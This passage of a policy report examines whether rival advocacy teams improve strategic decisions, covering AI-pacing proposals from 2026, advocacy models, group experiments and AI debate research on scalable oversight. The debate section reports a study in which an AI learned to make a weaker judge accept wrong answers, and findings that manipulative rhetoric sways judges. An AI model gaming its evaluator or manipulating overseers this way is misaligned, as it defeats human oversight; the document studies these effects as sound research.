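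The format, with its assigned positions and shared documents, was close to a strategy review. But the opposing team only had to show that the current strategy fell short, so it could win without a plan, a budget or an account of how its own approach might fail. Also, nobody was there to choose a strategy for the country.

| Exercise | What participants received | Decider present? | Known decision |
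|---|---|---|---|
| RAND "Day After" sessions | Official roles, with options written for them | Simulated adviser; no president | None |
| *Intelligence Rising* | States or companies to play | No | None |
| Harvard debate | A side for or against one strategy | No | None |

Some players in the RAND sessions were serving officials. They may have taken lessons back to work, but any effect would be hard to trace.

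### Amodei's second essay on pacing

In the public exchange of late 2026, unlike in the exercises, people with real power over frontier AI argued for different courses. It began with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Lotz (2026) dates to September in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Governments and industry in democracies would manage the pace of development together. The United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

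On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, including those a company used only internally.

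Amodei described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. It would try a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

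Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, especially one that China ignores, but none is a reason why governments could not arrange one that included China.

Amodei's case for Anthropic's strategy also depends on his belief that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices because staff and customers will prefer it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, and a rival team would have asked him to show that the pull towards safety is the larger effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained on 2 December that Amodei asserted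 his optimism about AI more than he argued for it.

### What a six-week delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, replied on 1 December. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported Amodei's first three principles and liked the waiting period, but thought the plan as a whole was too weak. He used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can do all the work of AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

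| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The longer waiting period does this well only if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, both generous assumptions. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the rule stays in place while AI speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

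The six-week pretraining delay did much worse. Lifland's median estimate was that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's staff could keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the next large model would start later but benefit from more of their research.

Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial, but his claim is compatible with Lifland's. Amodei was talking about what Anthropic gives up against its competitors and what it gains in preparation time, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. Six more weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Judging whether the delay was worthwhile would require knowing what Anthropic fixed in that time, which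 neither Lifland's estimate nor Amodei's comparison with competitors can show.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing.

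If a year of careful work is enough, Amodei's plan becomes much more plausible and a long international slowdown harder to justify. The two essays don't examine this crux in the same terms. Lifland read Amodei as implying that the United States could make the risk very small by slowing down on its own, though Lifland admitted that Amodei never says so. That reading is open to challenge because cooperation with China was one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan. If both men had appeared before the same decider, the decider could have asked Amodei what he meant.

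They also disagreed about how the government should decide what to block. Amodei wanted a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supported giving the government this power but thought disputed judgements were unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks of a new model well enough. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because officials could apply it without deciding whether a particular model was dangerous.

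### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

OpenAI made a different proposal on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies could go beyond one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

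Amodei's waiting period would delay a company's use of a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's limits would cap how capable models may become until companies prove their safeguards work. A government could adopt both, but OpenAI's plan depends more on measurement, because a capability limit has little effect if companies can't agree on how capable a model is.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. For example, a model that gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4 on those words. The measure has some appeal as a common yardstick because companies can calculate it with little computing power and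 compare models on the same text, as long as they agree on how to count words.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also expected that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

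The last objection is particularly serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or planning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous, and it would have an incentive to improve them in ways perplexity doesn't capture. This doesn't rule out Altman and Brockman's broader idea, since they could combine perplexity with tests of particular skills, but companies would then have to agree on which skills matter and how much each counts.

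### An argument without a judge

This exchange was better in some ways than the organised exercises. Amodei, Altman and Brockman run companies that could carry out parts of their plans, and Anthropic had already delayed a model. The critics raised specific objections that others can check. Within a week, readers had estimates of what two waiting periods would achieve and a clear explanation of how a limit on perplexity could fail.

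But the participants didn't have the same evidence. Anthropic knows what its researchers did with the extra six weeks and how its unreleased models behave, while Lifland has to estimate these things from outside. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had warned in 2024 that people who rely on public information probably have a limited or mistaken view of what AI companies are doing. Kaplan reduced this gap on one point by publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic might reduce it further if they can share what they find.

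All the main participants also had a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff, and either could benefit from rules that its rival would find harder to meet. That is a reason to have someone outside both companies test Kaplan's claims about perplexity, though it doesn't make them wrong. The AI Futures Project also had a position to defend, because in July 2026 it had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). To his credit, Lifland said he thought his model was too hard on Anthropic's delay.

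Nobody had organised the exchange to cover the main options, and it included no advocate of a centralised national project, of leaving companies alone or of deterrence by sabotage. Most of the argument was therefore about how to slow down and by how much. Participants did not have to give costs in a common format, say what would happen if their plans failed or answer everyone else's questions.

The exchange also had no decider, since Amodei and his critics posted their arguments online and no official had to say which of them was right. The closest candidate for that role may be the White House, where President Trump has created a task force on superintelligence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the task force had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. Eisenhower faced divided advisers too, but he gave teams a deadline and made them defend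 complete plans in front of him.

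## Theory and experiments on whether rival advocates help a judge

Economists have found a reason why teams arguing for rival strategies may turn up more evidence for a decider than one impartial group studying them all, even though the single group looks cheaper and fairer. Psychologists and AI researchers have also run experiments on whether people who hear opposing arguments reach better conclusions.

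### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, model a decider who hires people to look for evidence but can't see how hard they look. The decider also can't promise to pay for good evidence, because no outsider could settle a dispute about whether the evidence was good. Pay has to depend on the decision itself, which anyone can see. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model and give formulas for working through an example.

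Suppose a government can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There is a 50 per cent chance that strong evidence for expansion exists and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that strong evidence for cuts exists. Someone who looks for either kind has an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it exists, so each search succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Each search also costs the searcher $2,400 in effort. If both searches take place, the possible results are:

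| Evidence found | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| For expansion only | 24% | Expand |
| For cuts only | 24% | Cut |
| For both | 16% | No change |
| None | 36% | No change |

An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides gets the same pay as one who finds nothing, because the government leaves the programme alone in both cases. Paying for "no change" wouldn't help, since an investigator could earn that money without looking. The government therefore has to offer a bonus for a change in either direction.

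With a bonus of $10,000, one search earns the investigator $4,000 on average and costs $2,400. A second search costs the same but raises the chance of a bonus only from 40 to 48 per cent, because it sometimes finds evidence that cancels out what the first found. That adds only $800 on average, so the investigator won't do it. The bonus would have to reach $30,000 to make both searches worthwhile, and the government would then pay $14,400 on average for work that costs $4,800.

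Now suppose the government hires two advocates. One gets a bonus only if the programme expands and the other only if it shrinks. If both search, each wins 24 per cent of the time, so a bonus of $10,000 just covers the $2,400 cost of searching. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. The government pays about $4,800 on average for both searches, a third of what it would pay the investigator. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus could persuade the investigator to do both searches, because the second would not raise the chance of a bonus.

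Members of a strategy team rarely get bonuses, but their reputations and careers can motivate them in a similar way. An official gains influence when the president adopts their plan, whereas a neutral staff that reports good arguments on both sides may seem to have achieved little.

### When the argument for advocates weakens

The model assumes that the decider can't reward good evidence directly. In practice, a minister can promote a report's author for careful work, whatever the decision, and this makes a neutral investigator more attractive. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also pay for information and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts, so the theory doesn't depend entirely on this assumption.

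Beniers and colleagues also point out that if one advocate finds strong evidence early, the other can at best draw, and will give up unless a draw also pays. In the example, a second round of searching after an unsuccessful first round would have only a 13 per cent chance of success. To keep both advocates working, the government would have to offer $18,000 for "no change" and $36,000 for a win. The advocates could instead search in turn, as when spending ministries prepare their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. This costs less but either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

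Advocates in the model also can't conceal or forge anything. Real teams find evidence against their own side and have a reason to withhold it. According to Beniers and colleagues, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that the effect of withholding depends heavily on the decider. A sophisticated decider treats silence as a bad sign, while a naive one learns only what somebody says and so gains more from hearing opposing advocates. But even a sophisticated decider has to know what a team could have disclosed. Cutler had wanted every team to give a total cost, so Eisenhower could notice that Task Force B gave none.

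Advocates do more damage by distorting evidence than by concealing it. If they can make weak evidence look strong, they have no reason to search for better evidence, and the decider will hear two impressive cases whatever the facts are. This danger is greater with broad questions, such as the one about Soviet intentions in 1976.

Unequal resources weaken the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose the advocate for expansion still finds existing evidence 80 per cent of the time, but the advocate for cuts has a small staff and finds it only 20 per cent of the time. When strong evidence exists on both sides, the government should leave the programme alone, but 64 per cent of the time it would hear only the case for expansion, compared with 16 per cent if the advocates were equally capable. The weaker advocate would also need a bonus of $40,000 to make searching worthwhile, so with a bonus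 of $10,000 it would not search.

### George's multiple advocacy and Mason's counterplans

In ordinary bureaucratic politics, departments give conflicting advice, but the best-informed or best-connected department tends to win. Alexander George, a political scientist, wanted presidents to correct such imbalances deliberately. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that the executive make up for differences in advocates' resources, correct faults in the process before they affect the choice, and make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options.

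George counted expertise, access to information, analytical help and bargaining skill as resources. He also wanted enough time for a proper debate, with the president or a close aide involved. A "custodian" would oversee the process without pushing a policy of their own. George cited Robert Cutler, who ran Solarium, as an example of an aide with a limited and well-defined role, though Cutler probably had much less influence than a custodian would need to make powerful departments cooperate.

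He listed nine ways the process could go wrong. For instance, advisers may settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, or only a plan's supporters may examine its main assumptions. It may also happen that nobody speaks for an unpopular option, as in Solarium, where no team argued for détente.

George and Eric Stern reviewed thirty years of evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) and concluded that such practices had helped governments uncover avoidable errors. They acknowledged that governments had used multiple advocacy unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. It is also hard to separate the method's effect from the president's in case studies, because a president who wants to hear opposing advice may make better decisions anyway.

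Richard Mason had already proposed a similar method for companies in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). He wanted a technique that would expose a plan's hidden assumptions and suggest better ones. In his method, now usually called dialectical inquiry, analysts work out what would have to be true for the current plan to succeed, then build a counterplan on different but plausible assumptions. Supporters of the two plans debate in front of management, using the same data, and the managers form their own view.

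Mason tried this in a company, and other researchers ran further field studies. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, which reports an early controlled test, observed that participants in these studies generally liked the method but that nobody had shown it led to better plans. Richard Cosier asked whether the counterplan was necessary, because a devil's advocate might expose the same assumptions without writing one. The answer matters a good deal to a government because most of the cost of a competing-team strategy review is in developing the alternatives.

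### Experiments with groups that plan and argue

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory study of 120 MBA students, who worked in small groups on a business case. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members wrote a recommendation and the other half wrote an opposing one based on contrary assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a recommendation and the other half only criticised it. Both kinds of group then argued until they agreed on a strategy. The consensus groups discussed the case with no one assigned to disagree.

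The two methods that used conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, produced better recommendations than consensus did and better statements of the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but not better recommendations. This supports Mason's claim about assumptions but suggests that a good critic may improve the final choice about as much as a second plan does.

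Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of their group's decision. Acceptance matters to a government because officials who resent a decision can delay it or carry it out badly. But acceptance is poor evidence that a decision is sound, since people can be comfortable with a plan nobody has seriously questioned.

In later experiments, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either form of conflict did better than the average of their members working alone, while consensus groups did not. Assigned conflict apparently made groups use knowledge that some members already had, which explains part of the advantage in quality.

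Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied more experienced people, middle managers who used the methods more than once. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, and groups worked faster and better with practice. Most government teams would be using the method for the first time, so they might do worse than these managers did by the end.

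Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments was less favourable to counterplans. Devil's advocacy clearly did better than giving people an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation, and there was no clear difference between it and devil's advocacy. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, summarised past research more favourably, as showing that both techniques improve on expert advice given without conflict.

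Schwenk's result is a serious warning for strategy reviews, because dialectical inquiry is the laboratory method most like them. However, in many of the early experiments, researchers wrote the counterplans by reversing the original plan's assumptions. Such a plan may be no better than an option nobody believes in, which Smith and colleagues advise governments to leave out. A team with weeks to work and its own costing adviser might produce a more useful alternative, though these experiments can't show that it would.

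One experiment, reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), did follow plans over a longer simulated period. Business students and experienced managers ran companies in a computer game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants were more satisfied with it. That contradicts the 1986 finding on satisfaction, so people don't always dislike organised conflict.

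How people argue may explain some of these differences. Allen Amason studied real management teams in *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) and separated disagreements about the task from personal ones. Teams that argued more about the task tended to report better decisions and greater acceptance of them, while teams with more personal conflict reported the opposite. The teams described their own decisions, so successful teams may have remembered their arguments as more constructive than they were.

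### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent could replace real disagreement. In 2001 she and her colleagues published experiments in which one member of a small group opposed the majority. Sometimes this person seemed sincere, and sometimes the others knew that the researchers had assigned the role. The three versions of the assigned role differed in what the group knew about the person's actual opinion.

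Groups came up with more and better solutions when the dissent seemed sincere than with any version of assigned dissent. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the position they already held. Perhaps they felt that listening to an objection was enough and that they didn't need to take it seriously.

The dissenters were working for the researchers and made similar arguments in each condition, so the experiments tested the effect of appearing sincere, not whether believers think of better arguments. The results still support choosing team leaders who are known to hold the view they defend, as Kennan was in 1953.

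In all of these group experiments, the people who argued also made the decision, so they had to change their minds or give way. In a strategy review, the teams can keep disagreeing while someone else chooses, so experiments with an independent judge are more relevant.

### AI systems debate before a judge

Most of the recent experiments of that kind come from AI safety research. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them argue for opposing answers. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so judges could pick the right answer even if they couldn't work it out alone. The experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer while the judge questions it.

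Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters science-fiction stories and asked judges questions about them. The judges couldn't read the stories, but software checked whether the debaters' quotations were real. People chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing one adviser and 60 per cent without help. Debate also helped AI judges, but they got fewer answers right than people did.

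The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking those most likely to win over a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when they had a single adviser. Having an opponent apparently made persuasive skill helpful rather than harmful, at least when both sides could quote a text that contained the answer.

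Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. Debate clearly improved on judges answering unaided only when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. Even then, judges did better when they read the text themselves instead.

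The single adviser in these studies was also a weak comparison for debate, because researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few governments would ask their staff to do that. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and ran another test in which the adviser chose its own answer. Judges then believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one AI had chosen its answer, judges were much better at noticing when that answer was wrong.

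*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a stronger comparison, in which two advisers argued opposite sides without responding to each other. This setup closed most of the gap between a single adviser and debate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides, which is far easier to arrange than a live debate. However, judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, and there was no such trend with the separate advisers.

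### When people judge disputed or unfamiliar claims

Questions about a story don't engage people's existing opinions much, so later experiments used topics judges already had beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

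Debate mainly protected judges from being talked out of correct beliefs. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser. Sceptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the methods was too small to rule out chance. The sceptics are perhaps the better guide to how a decision-maker with firm views would respond.

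Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while the accuracy of those with one adviser fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The adviser group started about ten points higher, which may explain part of the difference in improvement.

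The researchers also tried different ways of combining several judges' opinions after the debates. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Discussion didn't help, as 63.0 per cent of people were right before it and 62.2 per cent after it. When AI judges had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. These results suggest that a decision-maker should ask advisers for their separate opinions before letting them seek a consensus.

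Judges can still be easy to mislead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with one AI rather than debates. It found that arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first answer, while people already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. A decider who knows little about the subject is therefore easier to mislead than one who has studied it, and deciders often call in advisers because they know little.

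### When debate does no better than separate advice

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. One AI proposed its own answer, and in the debates a critic chose whether to agree with it. Nobody had to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison with a single adviser was fairer than in most earlier work. Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of AI systems and made no real difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

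Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement. If the same holds for people, a decider might gain more from an expert critic and time to check the criticism than from a long debate.

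In a harder test, debate did worse than separate advice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult academic questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. Weaker AI judges answered 19.6 per cent correctly unaided, 49.2 per cent after a debate, and 57.0 per cent after reading the advisers' separate arguments.

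The judges were most accurate, at 62.1 per cent, when the advisers looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. Even this was slightly worse than always believing the better adviser, who was right 64.6 per cent of the time. The advisers nearly always came to agree, and the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the advisers in effect made the decision. That may be sensible when the advisers know much more than the judge, but human opponents may not agree so easily, as the forecasters' collaboration in 2023 showed. The advantage of collaboration also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues used more capable judges.

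| Experiment | Judges | Unaided or before | Separate advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI | 20% | 57% (two advisers) | 49% |

The tasks differed, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. All the experiments with people favour debate over a single adviser, but researchers had told that adviser which side to argue. The results can't show that debate would beat an honest staff free to reach its own conclusion, or two teams that submit written cases without meeting.

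AI systems that train on debates have many chances to learn what wins, and some of what they learn is unrelated to truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the AI learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the AI's best accuracy by about two percentage points.

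In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which sometimes kept it from explaining a point properly. Human advocates also learn what pleases a judge, especially if they appear before the same one repeatedly. Eisenhower gave his teams equal speaking time, which removes one way of winning without a better argument.

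### What evaluations of analytic techniques have found

Intelligence agencies have for years taught methods like these, including "Team A/Team B" and devil's advocacy, as structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning visible and reduce bias. The agencies adopted most of them because they seemed sensible, with little testing. In 2011 the National Academies urged the agencies to evaluate their methods scientifically.

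Evaluators have since learned more about how the techniques change reports than about whether they improve accuracy. In 2016 Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND reviewed a small sample of American intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications. That may be useful to a policymaker, but a report can discuss more possibilities and still give each the wrong probability. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for broader treatment.

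The best-known technique, "analysis of competing hypotheses", did poorly in a direct test. An analyst using it lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In a study published in 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer. Analysts trained in the technique were no more accurate than the others, and their probability estimates were less consistent. Statistically correcting the estimates and averaging those of several analysts helped much more.

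That result shows that a procedure can look rigorous and still fail to make analysts more accurate, but it doesn't directly count against Team A/Team B, in which different people build the opposing cases. Researchers don't appear to have run a comparable controlled test of Team A/Team B with working analysts, so the main evidence for it comes from cases like the one in 1976 and from experiments on related methods.

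### From short tasks to strategy

In most of the AI experiments, a judge spent minutes choosing between two answers, one of which was correct. A choice of AI strategy has no answer key, because it depends partly on the values of the person making it.

The experiments are more relevant to particular claims within a plan. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were like a president who hasn't read the documents but can have staff verify a quotation. Rival teams could similarly help a president judge a disputed budget, or whether inspectors can find hidden data centres. They would probably help less with judging how long alignment will take, because the president would have nothing to check.

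The group experiments used open-ended problems closer to strategy, but researchers mostly rated the written plans, and nobody carried them out. Participants had hours rather than weeks, and no departments to protect. A better test would give experienced officials costed plans containing known errors. Some officials would hear rival teams defend the plans, while others would get a report from a single staff with the same budget and time. Researchers could then count how many errors each group found and check whether finding them changed its choice.

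## What separates informative reviews from politicised ones

An informative review gives the decider a reason to change course, or a better reason for staying on it. A politicised review lends support to a policy that its sponsors already prefer. The five cases below turned out very differently, and they differ on eight points that might explain why. (The forecasters' collaboration of 2023 and the recent AI exercises are missing because no decision depended on them.)

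| | Solarium, 1953 | Technical panels, 1976 | Objectives panel, 1976 | Cyberspace commission, 2018–20 | Energy Department group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Strategy | Estimate | Estimate | Strategy | Estimate, with policy advice |
| Sponsor | President | CIA director, under pressure from an advisory board | Same | Congress | Energy secretary |
| Decider committed to hearing all sides? | Yes | On paper; the final review apparently never happened | Same | Commissioners were; Congress wasn't | No |
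| Choice of members | Planners matched people to each case | Technical experts | Organisers wanted sombre views | Staff formed three task forces | Secretary picked known doubters |
| Equal teams and evidence? | Largely | Same evidence | Same evidence, but senior critics faced junior analysts | Largely | No second team |
| Claims people could check | Some, mainly costs | Most | Some on weapons, few on aims | Few | Many |
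| Synthesis | National Security Council staff | None, by design | None, by design | Commissioners seeking consensus | None |
| Confidentiality | Papers secret for 30 years | Secret | Secret, then leaked | Published report | Hidden until publication |
| Effect on a decision | Helped to end "liberation" | Disputed | Small on the estimate, larger in politics | Many laws, no choice between strategies | EPA cited the report, then dropped it |

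Five cases are too few to show which of the eight differences mattered, especially since several of the differences tend to occur together. For example, a sponsor who wants a particular answer is likely to pick like-minded members and avoid having a second team.

How a case is judged also depends on the test used. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that intelligence agencies use: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle considers none of them perfect, and they can give conflicting results. For example, the 1976 panel on missile accuracy argued its case properly but was wrong. The argument for each condition therefore has to rest partly on explaining what goes wrong without it, and on closer comparisons than the table allows.

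### What a decider learns from a predictable team

Suppose a president thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is more dangerous than the official estimate suggests. A panel studies the question and reports that the rival is more dangerous. How much the president should change that probability depends on how likely the panel was to report this even if it was false.

| Panel | Chance of an alarming report if the danger is greater | Chance of one if it isn't | President's estimate after an alarming report | After a reassuring report |
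|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would argue the same in any case | 100% | 100% | 40% | Never happens |
| Leans towards alarm | 95% | 80% | 44% | 14% |
| Could report either way | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |

For the panel that could report either way, the calculation is:

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 64 per cent

The panel that would argue the same case regardless of the facts leaves the president's estimate at 40 per cent. Its members may be honest, expert and right, but the president could have predicted their conclusion before they began. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, Senator Wallop complained that calling the objectives panel's outcome "predetermined" amounted to a charge of academic dishonesty. The calculation doesn't depend on dishonesty, because sincere people whom a sponsor picks for their shared opinion are as predictable as a hired advocate.

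Someone who hears the conclusion and mistakes the panel for an open one will move from 40 to 64 per cent, when they should have stayed at 40. A politicised review can influence people in this way. Publishing how the sponsor chose the members is an easy safeguard, but it protects only readers who notice it.

A team whose conclusion is predictable can still be useful if it brings evidence that the president's staff can verify. Suppose a certain kind of test record has a 60 per cent chance of existing if the danger is greater and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, and the team will find the record if it exists. If the team produces the record, the president's estimate of the chance that the danger is greater should rise from 40 to 67 per cent; otherwise it should fall to 25 per cent. A strategy review can therefore assign teams their conclusions. Eisenhower could learn from how much Task Force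 C's policy of rolling back Soviet power would cost, even though the team's support for it told him nothing.

He could also learn from what a team would not defend. Hudson recounts that at a 1988 symposium, Kennan said his team had been free to state where it disagreed with its assigned line. Goodpaster recalled that the rollback team had rejected the idea of a "year of maximum danger", a point of no return that NSC-68 had warned about. Such a concession resembles a reassuring report from the panel that leans towards alarm, which is rare and changes the president's beliefs a lot. Both men were speaking 35 years later, but Lay's summaries, written at the time, also show Task Force B rejecting a preventive war.

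### What the three panels of 1976 can and can't separate

The contrast among Bush's three B Teams is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. All three worked under Cherne's ground rules, but only the technical panels had a real exchange with the government's analysts, so good rules were not enough to produce one.

The comparison can't show whether the question or the staffing made the difference, because the panels differed in both. To separate the two, Bush would have needed a mixed panel on Soviet aims, or a panel on missile accuracy made up entirely of pessimists. Pipes also helped choose his own panel's members. Minutes of the panel's first meeting, released by the CIA, show that he hoped to recruit Nitze.

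The teams also differed in prestige. Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, quotes Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official who likened the meeting with Pipes and Nitze to a high-school football team playing Washington's professionals. Mitchell also quotes Stansfield Turner's view that the CIA side took extreme positions in self-defence. If he was right, a one-sided panel can spoil its opponents' work as well as its own. But Turner took over the agency only after the exercise, and Garthoff, another former official, found in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims instead became more cautious and equivocal.

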